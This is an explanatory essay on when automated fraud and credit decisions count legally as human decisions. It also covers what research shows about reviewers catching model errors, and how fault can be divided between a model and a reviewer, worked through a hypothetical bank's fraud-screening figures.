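The label an organisation chooses does not bind a court. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case* reports that a bank refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, because of a score from the credit agency SCHUFA. She brought a claim against the agency. SCHUFA replied that it did not make decisions because the harm to a borrower came from the lender's independent decision, according to National Law Review.

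In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument. EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had explained that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the bank's behaviour made the score a decision. The same score might only be advice at a bank that often ignored it.

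The court also wanted to avoid a gap in borrowers' rights. People affected by an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic. If only the lender counted as making the decision, the agency could keep its method secret, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. After the ruling, the agency must provide this information too, as the lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

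This reasoning separates the invented bank's payments into two groups. The software declines every payment that scores 0.95 or above, so the bank relies on the score completely. Between 0.80 and 0.95, analysts release four payments in five, so the score determines whether the customer has to wait, but the analysts largely decide whether the payment goes through. If the provider calculated the scores itself and sent them to the bank, and a declined payment affected the customer as seriously as a refused loan, a court might treat the provider as the one deciding the automatic declines. The court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it, so a bank that follows the score in 70% of cases cannot be sure whether it does.

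### The British test: whether a person could change the outcome

Until 5 February 2026, British law prohibited most solely automated decisions with significant effects. Organisations may now generally make them if they provide safeguards, as the law firm Kingsley Napley explains. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and challenge it, and have a person review it on request. Organisations now have less reason to pretend that a person decided, because they can usually admit to automation without having to stop using it.

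A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. In its draft guidance of March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the ICO expects a person to assess the case while this can still affect the outcome, to have the authority to change it, and to consider the relevant facts. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits. The reviewer has to do this for every decision about a person, so checking a random sample is not enough. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later in 2026.

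Under the draft, the hypothetical bank's 500 automatic declines would remain automated decisions whatever the bank did afterwards. An appeals officer looks only at the cases that customers challenge, and by then the payment has failed. Checking 50 of the declines would help the bank measure its errors but leave the other 450 unreviewed. Even the 2,000 holds are automated, because the software imposes them before an analyst opens the alert. The analyst's review can make only the later release or refusal a human decision.

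The law would treat the individual declines as automated, though the bank might say that its head of fraud operations made all 500 decisions when she set the threshold. The ICO accepts that some automatic results are really human decisions. If a shop decides in advance which types of payment card it takes, the software that rejects the others is only applying the shop's rule. But a fraud score involves evaluating the customer's personal information, and the head of fraud operations could not have known in advance which payments would score 0.96. She should still answer for the threshold. "Solely automated" describes how an organisation reached a decision, and does not mean that no person is responsible for it.

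The safeguards apply only if the decision affects the customer significantly. The ICO gives freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud as an example of a decision that can have such an effect. A declined payment may be trivial for one customer but cause another to lose her flat. The ICO advises the bank to apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently tell such customers apart.

### The Californian test: what the reviewer must know and do

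California's privacy regulator adopted rules in July 2025 for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to National Law Review. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the conditions quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

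Earlier drafts also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports businesses' objection that this could include spreadsheets and calculators. The regulator then narrowed the definition. Critics complained that companies could now escape the rules by adding a token reviewer. They pointed to automation bias and asked the regulator to require that reviewers have enough time and resources as well as authority.

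In *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to such comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency declined to add those words. It argued that analysing the output already includes spending the necessary time on it, and that a business "cannot self-certify out" of the rules. It also rejected a request from the other side to accept a reviewer who can analyse results but does not review each one.

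The critics still have a point, because the conditions do not include a minimum review time and a business will judge its own reviewers first. An analyst with 20 seconds per alert would probably fail the test if the regulator investigated, but until then the bank could tell its customers that a person had decided.

### What the override rate can prove

How often reviewers overrule the model is one piece of evidence about who decides, and it is easy to collect. The European court relied on such a pattern when it noted that the bank almost always followed a low score. Earlier British and European guidance, which Data Protection Report summarises, similarly advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply an automated recommendation.

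The invented bank's analysts release 1,590 of the 2,000 held payments, an override rate of 79.5%. Suppose a rival bank also holds 2,000 payments a day, but its analysts release only 10, or 0.5%. The low rate could mean that the rival's analysts accept whatever the software suggests, or that few of the held payments are legitimate.

| Review team | Legitimate payments among 2,000 held | Released | Frauds released | Legitimate payments refused |
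|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bank | 1,700 | 1,590 | 60 | 170 |
| Invented bank, if analysts released payments at random | 1,700 | 1,590 | about 240 | about 350 |
| Rival bank with similar alerts, at best | 1,700 | 10 | 0 | 1,690 |
| Rival bank with a very accurate model and careful analysts | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival bank with a very accurate model and random releases | 10 | 10 | about 10 | about 10 |

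If 1,700 of the rival's held payments are legitimate, its analysts must be wrongly refusing at least 1,690 of them, which careful review could not explain. In general, if L held payments are legitimate and analysts release R payments, they wrongly refuse at least L − R. With a more accurate model, L might be only 10. Analysts who examined every payment and released exactly those 10 would have an override rate of 0.5% and make no errors. They would agree with the model on the other 1,990 because each payment was fraudulent, not because the model had flagged it.

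A high override rate by itself proves no more than a low one. Analysts who released 1,590 payments at random would overrule the model as often as the invented bank's analysts do, but miss about four times as many frauds.

The rate can also reflect an instruction. If the rival's managers had told analysts to release no more than 10 payments a day, the rate would be low because the analysts obeyed, and the managers would have decided in advance that almost every held payment would fail. So in the nH Predict case, the records of targets and performance reviews matter more than how often the staff agreed with the projection.

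It is hard to tell the careful analysts from the careless ones in the last two rows by looking at ordinary records. With 10 legitimate payments among 2,000 alerts and 20 analysts, each analyst sees a legitimate one about every two days, and the bank seldom learns that a refused payment was legitimate. The bank could tell the analysts apart sooner by planting cases it knows the model gets wrong and counting how many each analyst catches.

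## Can reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

A reviewer improves on a model only if the mistakes she corrects matter more than the ones she adds. To do that, she must have information the model lacks, notice when it matters, and be free to act on it. Suppose a model flags a payment to an unknown recipient as possible fraud, and an analyst phones the customer and learns that the recipient is the customer's new landlord. The model didn't have that information, so the analyst can correct its mistake. But she won't if she trusts the model's score too much to phone, or if she refuses the payment anyway because her manager counts only missed frauds.

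*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a similar list by Sterz and others that also includes self-control, which a tired person may lack, and the motivation to do the job properly. In the paper's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this frustrating and ineffective.

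### Two kinds of reviewer error

Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept wrong outputs, while algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a system's advice after seeing it fail, can lead them to reject correct ones.

At the invented bank, a hold is a warning that a payment may be fraudulent. The analysts refuse 170 of the 1,700 legitimate payments they review (10%), which means accepting a wrong warning. They release 60 of the 300 frauds they review (20%), which means rejecting a correct one. These rates exclude payments that the software passes or declines without review.

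To find out whether the analysts are worth having, the bank should compare their errors with those the software could make without them. If the software released all 2,000 held payments, it would miss 300 frauds, and if it refused them all, it would stop 1,700 legitimate payments. The analysts make 230 errors, of which 60 are missed frauds and 170 are wrongful refusals. If a missed fraud is c times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the analysts' errors have a weighted total of 60c + 170, compared with 300c for releasing everything and 1,700 for refusing everything. The analysts therefore do better than both whenever c is between about 0.7 and 25.5.

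The scores themselves are a harder standard for the analysts to beat. The software could refuse the 410 held payments with the highest scores, the same number the analysts refuse now. If more than 240 of those were fraudulent, the software would be selecting fraudulent payments more accurately than the analysts do. The bank cannot yet make this comparison because its figures do not show how many of the 300 frauds score close to 0.95 and how many close to 0.80.

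### When the AI gives a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School, with 1,372 people, that deliberately produced wrong AI outputs to measure how people responded. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender."

In the first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. 121 people worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it up to answer some puzzles correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer confidently on others. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong.

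Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than the people who worked alone (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a wrong answer, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to do so.

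The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The participants also don't solve puzzles as their job, and they had little reason to care about the result.

But specialists make similar mistakes in their own field. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn ligament on 200 knee scans, both with and without AI. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI to automation bias, which they found at every level of expertise.

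The clinicians made far fewer errors with the AI, even though it caused some of its own. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without it to 96.4% with it, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. In 1,000 readings, that is 128 errors without AI and 36 with it. Automation bias explains about 16 of those 36 errors, which is almost half of them but less than 2% of all readings.

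The balance can be far worse if the AI is wrong more often than its users expect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced radiologists read 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8%, and even very experienced ones only 45.5%. All three groups read roughly 80% correctly when the suggestion was right. A real product that was wrong in 30% of cases might soon lose its users' trust.

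A more accurate model can also make its users less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. If the invented bank improves its model, it should therefore check again what share of errors its analysts catch.

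### Do people and AI do better together?

Most experiments compare people with AI to people without it. An organisation that already has a model also needs to know whether a person and the model together do better than the model alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, conventionally considered a medium-sized effect. Only 171 of the comparisons also included the AI working alone, and in those the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

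The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, when they pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. That analysis is closer to the bank's case, because a fraud model is not generative AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that, in the same analysis, the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI to begin with, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which a person's accuracy rose from 55% to 69% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was 73% accurate.

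A bank should not remove its reviewers just because its model is better on average, since they may still know more about certain payments. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this comparison is exploratory and does not establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

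### Call screeners who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch a model's mistakes comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. If the software predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

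The county later discovered that the software had calculated some of its inputs wrongly, partly because database queries had mistakenly returned zeros. Staff had therefore seen some wrong scores during real work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared those scores with the ones the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

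The staff had good sources of their own. They had heard the caller's account, which the software did not have, and could look up the family's records. If an update fed wrong account ages into a fraud model, an analyst could also check the score against her own information, as long as her screen showed the correct ages. If her screen used the same faulty data, she would have nothing independent to compare the score with.

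The study is limited because most of the errors were small, and calling a score "wrong" meant only that the software had miscalculated it. A screener who rejected such a score could still be mistaken about the child.

Reviewers also differ from one another. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that risk scores for defendants awaiting trial had less effect on jailing than expected, largely because judges varied widely in how closely they followed the scores. A team's average can hide a few people who improve on the score and others who would do better to follow it, so the bank would have to measure each analyst's performance.

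### Tests with fraud analysts

Few published experiments have involved professional fraud analysts. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports the most useful one, in a setting that closely resembles the invented bank. A large online retailer automatically approved payments with low fraud scores, rejected those with high scores, and sent the rest to analysts. About 15% of the payments sent to analysts were fraudulent.

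Three of the retailer's analysts judged 500 past payments under each of seven conditions. They could approve a payment, reject it or pass it to a senior analyst. They saw only the payment data in the first condition, the model's score as well in the second, and also an explanation of the score in the other five. Each explanation listed six pieces of data. Three explanations used common methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME) to pick the data that had affected the score most. The other two were shams, one listing randomly chosen data and the other plainly irrelevant data.

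| What the analysts saw | Average time | Frauds blocked | Legitimate payments blocked | Sent to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 79 seconds | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51 seconds | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 67 seconds | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 66 seconds | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| With LIME explanation | 58 seconds | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
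| With random explanation | 56 seconds | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant explanation | 62 seconds | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The model's score made the analysts faster and reduced the number of legitimate payments they blocked, but they caught no more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model may pick up the same signals as the analysts. If so, the analysts have little basis for correcting it unless they get information elsewhere, for example by phoning the customer.

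The explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. The lower shares of blocked frauds were not significantly different from the share with the score alone, and each condition included only about 75 frauds. With two of the three real methods, analysts were significantly more confident in their decisions but no more accurate.

The researchers also weighted the two errors by their cost to the retailer. They counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value. For a blocked legitimate payment, they assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future business, worth three times the payment. The expected loss from a wrongful block was therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the payment's value, so a missed fraud of the same size cost 3.75 times as much. By this measure, the score brought no significant improvement, because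 it mainly reduced wrongful blocks, the less costly error.

*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier test with the same analysts, reached a different conclusion. The analysts became less accurate when they saw the score, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the payments in that test were fraudulent, far more than in the analysts' normal work, and it treated both kinds of error as equally costly. The later test is more realistic, but it had only three analysts. They also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences.

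A study of doctors supports the doubts about explanations. Researchers showed 572 clinicians in 13 American states nine descriptions of hospital patients, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Systematically biased AI made their diagnoses less accurate, and image-based explanations did not correct this, JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports. In the 2026 meta-analysis, by contrast, AI that provided explanations helped people more on average. Generative AI can give reasons in sentences, which may be easier to check than a list of influential data, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

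The retailer's analysts also caught only half of the frauds they reviewed, while the invented bank's analysts catch 80%. At the retailer's rate, the invented bank would miss about 152 of the 300 frauds it holds each day, instead of 60. Its analysts have more time and can phone customers, but a real bank should not assume that this makes up the difference.

### Which cases should go to which analyst

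If people are better than the model only on some payments, the bank could try to send reviewers only those payments. Methods called "learning to defer" estimate, for each case, whether the model or a person is likely to make the less costly error. Versions for several reviewers also choose which reviewer gets the case.

Suppose one analyst misses 10% of frauds and refuses 20% of legitimate payments, while a more lenient colleague misses 30% and refuses 5%. For a payment with a probability p of being fraudulent, the expected cost of an analyst's errors is

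p × m × c + (1 − p) × w

Here m is the share of frauds the analyst misses, w is the share of legitimate payments the analyst refuses, and c is again the cost of a missed fraud relative to a wrongful refusal. If c is 3.75, the lenient analyst is better for payments less than about 17% likely to be fraudulent, and the strict one is better for the rest. The bank would also have to limit how many cases each analyst gets, or the best ones would soon have too little time.

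This is promising in theory, but there is little evidence from real teams, and the analysts in *FiFAR* are simulated. Real analysts may change their habits when they notice they now get only difficult cases.

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) looks at a different way to select cases. An AI agent with a fixed set of tools investigates a payment, and disagreement between the agent and the fraud model helps determine whether a person reviews the payment. This could save analysts time on clear cases. But the agent relies on the fraud model, so both may make the same mistake.

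The bank could also hide the model's output where it is likely to mislead people. The knee-scan researchers identified a range of AI outputs that often led clinicians to a wrong diagnosis, and estimated that withholding the AI's advice in this range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, use a second model to decide which predictions to withhold from clinicians, and conclude that this can improve how well clinicians and AI perform together. At the invented bank, hiding the score would not remove all of its influence, because the analyst would still know that the software had held the payment for some reason.

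### A blocked payment often leaves no answer

To send payments to the right analyst, the bank needs to know each analyst's error rates. It usually cannot calculate them from its own records because it does not find out whether the refused payments were fraudulent. A legitimate customer might pay another way, give up or move to another bank, and a fraudster is unlikely to admit the fraud.

Suppose that victims report all 60 of the frauds released at the invented bank. The bank then knows that the other 1,530 of the 1,590 released payments were legitimate, but it does not know how many of the 410 payments the analysts refused were fraudulent. If all 410 were fraudulent, the analysts missed 60 of 470 frauds, or 13%, and refused no legitimate payments. If all 410 were legitimate, the analysts missed all 60 frauds and refused 410 of 1,940 legitimate payments, or 21%. The true rates of 20% and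 10% lie within these ranges, but the bank cannot narrow the ranges using its records alone.

The gap can also damage the next version of the model. If the bank labels all 410 refused payments as fraud and uses them for training, 170 of the labels will be wrong. The new model would learn to repeat the analysts' mistakes, and its agreement with the analysts would look like accuracy.

The bank could release a random few of the refused payments to see what happens, but this would be expensive because 59% of them are fraudulent. Phoning a random tenth of the customers would be safer. At ten minutes each, 41 calls a day would take one analyst almost seven hours. A call usually settles whether the customer sent the payment herself. It is less reliable if a fraudster persuaded her to send it, because she may believe the payment is genuine.

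### Remedies and their evidence

Analysts can limit the model's influence by making a judgement before they see the score. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that "cognitive forcing", or designing a system to make people think before they accept the AI's answer, can reduce over-reliance. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* passes on similar advice that radiologists should read a colleague's earlier report only after interpreting the scan themselves.

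It is unclear whether fraud analysts would benefit from judging a payment before seeing the score. At the retailer, analysts without the score took 28 seconds longer per payment and blocked more legitimate ones, yet caught no more fraud. Over 2,000 alerts, the extra time adds up to nearly two working days for one analyst. But the experiment did not test showing the score after an initial judgment, because analysts either saw it from the start or never saw it. That order might still help by making analysts more willing to admit doubt. They passed 5.9% of payments to a senior colleague without the score and 2.2% with it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

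Reminding reviewers of their responsibility looks less promising. In a hiring study that BrainFacts describes, emphasising that the final decision was theirs did not help, while ratings on several separate factors helped more than one overall score. The threat of blame can also make analysts refuse too many payments.

To fill some of the gaps in its records, the bank could plant errors in the queue, using old payments with known outcomes, and tell analysts afterwards whether they were right. The third Wharton experiment indirectly supports this approach. Of 450 people recruited online, about half were paid for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. The experiment could not separate the effect of the money from the effect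 of the feedback, and even with both, people followed most of the wrong answers.

Frauds should make up the usual 15% of the planted payments, since the two retailer tests suggest that an unrealistic mix can change the result. Suppose each analyst gets five planted payments a day, which takes 24 minutes. After 20 working days, she has judged 100, including 15 frauds. If she catches 80% of frauds, her measured rate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. For the whole team, which has judged 300 planted frauds, the typical error is about 2 points. The bank could judge the team after a month, but should wait much longer before it judges one analyst by the frauds she missed.

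Smaller queues give analysts more time to look for facts, but may not make them question the model. In the second Wharton experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9% when the chatbot was available, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). However, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that some earlier studies found that time pressure can increase over-reliance.

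More review can also add errors. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models security alerts mathematically. When analysts have time to check every alert instead of 12% of them, the rate of false alarms that lead to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the model assumes that analysts recognise only 90% of the real attacks they see. The model uses the same 90% for every workload, so it cannot show whether a shorter queue makes analysts more accurate.

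A second reviewer has the same drawback. Suppose another analyst at the invented bank independently rechecks all 410 refusals, with the same error rates as the first, and her decision is final. She would release 153 of the 170 legitimate payments, but also 48 of the 240 frauds. If a missed fraud costs 3.75 times as much as a wrongful refusal, those 48 frauds cost as much as 180 wrongful refusals. That exceeds the 153 she corrects, so the second check does slightly more harm than good. If she could see her colleague's decision, she might just agree with it, and the bank would gain even less.

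A second review is more useful if the reviewer learns something new. At the retailer, a senior analyst could research a doubtful payment further or contact the customer. The researchers allowed ten minutes for this and assumed, without testing it, that the senior analyst was always right. Spending ten minutes on each of the invented bank's 410 refusals would take almost nine senior analysts a day. With fewer analysts, the bank would have to reserve these reviews for the payments where a call is most likely to change the decision.

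## How fault can be divided between model and reviewer in a single case

A complaint is usually about one payment. An investigator cannot tell why a customer's deposit failed from an error rate measured over thousands of payments, such as the 10% of legitimate payments that the invented bank's analysts refuse. The investigator usually starts with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular step.

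### Three payments

Suppose the bank investigates three payments from the same day:

- A customer paid £900 for a holiday flat that does not exist. The payment scored 0.62, below the review threshold of 0.80, so the software let it pass.
- A customer paid £2,000 to a fraudster posing as a car dealer. The payment scored 0.88, the software held it, and an analyst released it.
- A customer tried to pay a £1,500 deposit to a genuine landlord. The payment scored 0.91, the software held it, and an analyst refused it. She spent £120 on a hotel before she could pay another way.

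No analyst saw the payment for the holiday flat, so no analyst's decision caused that loss. A score of 0.80 or more would have sent the payment to an analyst, who would probably have stopped it, because the analysts stop 80% of the frauds they review. The low score is therefore probably a cause of the loss, and so is the threshold, because a threshold of 0.60 would also have sent the payment to an analyst.

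The but-for test identifies causes of a loss, many of which involve no fault. In the car case, the customer would have kept her money if the analyst had refused the payment. She would also have kept it if the model had scored the payment 0.95, but sending a doubtful payment to a person was not an error. Her wish to buy a car also passes the test, though it was not a fault.

The landlord's deposit would have gone through if the model had scored it below 0.80 or if the analyst had released it. Correcting either step would have prevented the whole harm, so each step accounts for 100% of it and the total is 200%. Causal shares can add up to more than 100% because two steps can both be necessary for the same result.

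People do not seem to divide causation into shares of a fixed total. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated separately how far a developer, an AI system and a human had caused a harm. The average ratings were 70.9 for the developer, 63.9 for the AI system and 62.0 for the human, though they varied a lot with the version of the case.

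### The equal split

The bank and its provider may still want shares that add up to 100%, for example to divide the compensation. They can calculate these with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. The method goes through every order in which the errors could have occurred and, in each one, assigns the harm to the error that completes it.

In the case of the landlord's deposit, the model's false alarm and the analyst's error can be considered in two orders. In both, the harm is complete only when the second error is added. Each error comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 50% of the fault.

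This split is simple but reflects little of what happened in the case. The analyst gets 50% whether she refused the payment after 20 seconds or after a careful review and two unanswered calls. Her share also depends on how many other steps the investigator lists. If the threshold counts as a third necessary step, her share falls to 33%, although she did nothing differently.

The Shapley value also gives the same answer in very different situations. Suppose two analysts review a payment at the same time, either can block it, and both wrongly do so. Neither refusal passes the but-for test, because the other analyst would have blocked the payment anyway. The Shapley value gives each analyst 50% of the fault, just as it does when both errors are necessary for the outcome.

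Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) add in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* that the method can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. At the bank, an analyst who handled the most difficult alerts might receive more blame than a colleague who avoided them.

### What the score changed

A claim that a step caused an outcome also depends on what the investigator imagines happening instead of that step. This affects all 170 legitimate payments that the analysts wrongly block each day.

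| Change to the process | Wrongful blocks by analysts that remain | Wrongful blocks that disappear |
|---|---|---|
| The software lets all 2,000 held payments pass | 0 | 170 |
| The software still holds them, but hides the score from the analysts | 34 | 136 |
| The analysts judge every held payment correctly | 0 | 170 |

The middle row shows what would happen if analysts who could not see the score blocked only 2% of the 1,700 legitimate payments instead of 10%. They would block 34, and the other 136 wrongful blocks would be due to the score's influence. Depending on the comparison, all 170 wrongful blocks can be attributed to the alerts or to the analysts' mistakes, and 136 to the visible scores. Removing the alerts would also let through the 240 frauds that the analysts now stop.

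The figure of 136 depends on several assumptions. The 2% is invented. The analysts must have the same payments, information and time in both situations, and even without the score they know that the software held each payment for some reason. The calculation also assumes that the 34 payments they would block without the score are among the 170 they block with it. If 10 of the 34 were different payments, the score would have caused 146 wrongful blocks and prevented 10, which is still a net 136.

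A real score could even have the opposite effect. In the test by Amarasinghe and colleagues, the retailer's analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments when they could see the score. To find out, the bank would have to run its own trial, hiding the score on a random tenth of alerts and phoning the customers whose payments the analysts refused.

Even a good trial gives only a probability for one customer. If the score changed 136 of the 170 decisions, there is an 80% chance that it changed the decision on the landlord's deposit. Civil courts normally treat anything more than 50% likely as certain, as Douer and Meyer (2023) explain in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. If a court accepted the bank's average as proof, all 170 customers could show that the score changed their decisions, although it changed only 136. If the score had changed 45% of the decisions,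 no customer could show this.

### How much of the outcome the analysts determine

Instead of comparing two versions of the process, an investigator can ask how well the software's output predicts the result. If the output alone reveals what will happen to every payment, the people in the process add nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, turn this idea into a measure of human responsibility:

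Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, here whether the bank stops a payment, and Y is the automation's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain result has zero. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. The measure is 0 if the automation fully determines the outcome, and 1 if its output gives no information about the outcome.

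The invented bank stops 910 of its 1,000,000 daily payments, 500 automatically and 410 through its analysts. Since almost every payment goes through, the uncertainty about whether a payment will be stopped is only about 0.0105 bits. The software's action (pass, hold or decline) settles the outcome of all but the 2,000 held payments. The analysts block 20.5% of those, which leaves 0.732 bits of uncertainty for each held payment, or 0.00146 bits averaged over all payments. That is about 14% of the original uncertainty.

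Among the held payments alone, the analysts' share is 100% if they see only the flag, because every payment has the same output, "held", which cannot help to predict which ones they will block. If they also see the score, their share may fall. Suppose they block 35% of the 1,000 held payments with the highest scores and 6% of the rest. They still block 410 payments, but the score now helps to predict which ones, so their share falls to 86%.

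The same analysts' share of responsibility on the same day can be 14% or 100%, depending on which payments the investigator counts. Both figures are correct, but a bank could quote the lower one to show that its staff matter little, or the higher one to show that they control every alert.

The measure also does not reflect the quality of a decision. Analysts who blocked 410 held payments at random would get the same 14%. If they approved whatever the software suggested, they would get 0%, although they may be at fault for doing so. The other 86% does not belong to the model alone, since the manager who set the thresholds helped determine the software's actions.

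Douer and Meyer designed the measure to compare systems before anyone uses them. In their simulations of people working with an automated classifier, the human share fell below 20% once the classifier was more than twice as good as the person at telling the two kinds of case apart. The simulations assumed that people were perfectly rational and knew how good the classifier was. The result suggests that adding a reviewer to a much better model may not provide the human control that was promised.

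The measure requires stable behaviour over many cases, so it cannot be calculated for a single event. Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper offers two others that can. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the reviewer. It compares the probability the reviewer should have reached using all the information with the probabilities based on the system's information alone and on the reviewer's alone. The closer the combined probability is to the system's, the smaller the reviewer's share.

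In one example, 20% of cases are genuine signals. Judging by the system's alarm alone, there is a 72% chance that the case at hand is one, but judging by the reviewer's observation alone, the chance is only 1%. Combining the two gives 8%, and she contributes 79% of the information. She rejects the alarm, but the case turns out to be a genuine signal.

The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given what she knew:

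reasonableness = e^(U chosen) / e^(U best)

U is the expected value of an action, and the best action scores 1. Rejecting the alarm had the higher expected value, so the analyst's decision scores 1 despite the bad result. This fits the principle that analysts answer for how they review a payment, not for bad luck.

The score is less reliable because it depends on the units. Suppose an analyst phones the customer and the answer lowers the chance of fraud from 15% to 1.7%, but she refuses the payment anyway. If a wrongful refusal costs 1 unit and a missed fraud costs 3.75, her refusal scores 0.40. If the same costs are expressed in pounds, as £20 and £75, it scores almost zero. An investigator can use the formula to find the better action, but should not read 0.40 as "40% reasonable".

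### Causal models of blame

Some researchers instead write down the whole process as a set of equations and change one step at a time. This helps when the but-for test fails. Suppose a second analyst reviews a payment only if the first decides to release it. The first wrongly refuses it, but the second would have refused it too. Under the but-for test, the first analyst's refusal was not a cause, although she is the only person who blocked the payment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use a definition of cause that lets the investigator hold fixed the fact that the second analyst did nothing. With that held fixed, the payment would have gone through if the first analyst had released it, so her refusal was a cause.

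They measure blame by comparing the chosen action with an alternative. The starting point is how much more likely the action made the harm. They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the person more:

blame = (increase in the chance of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

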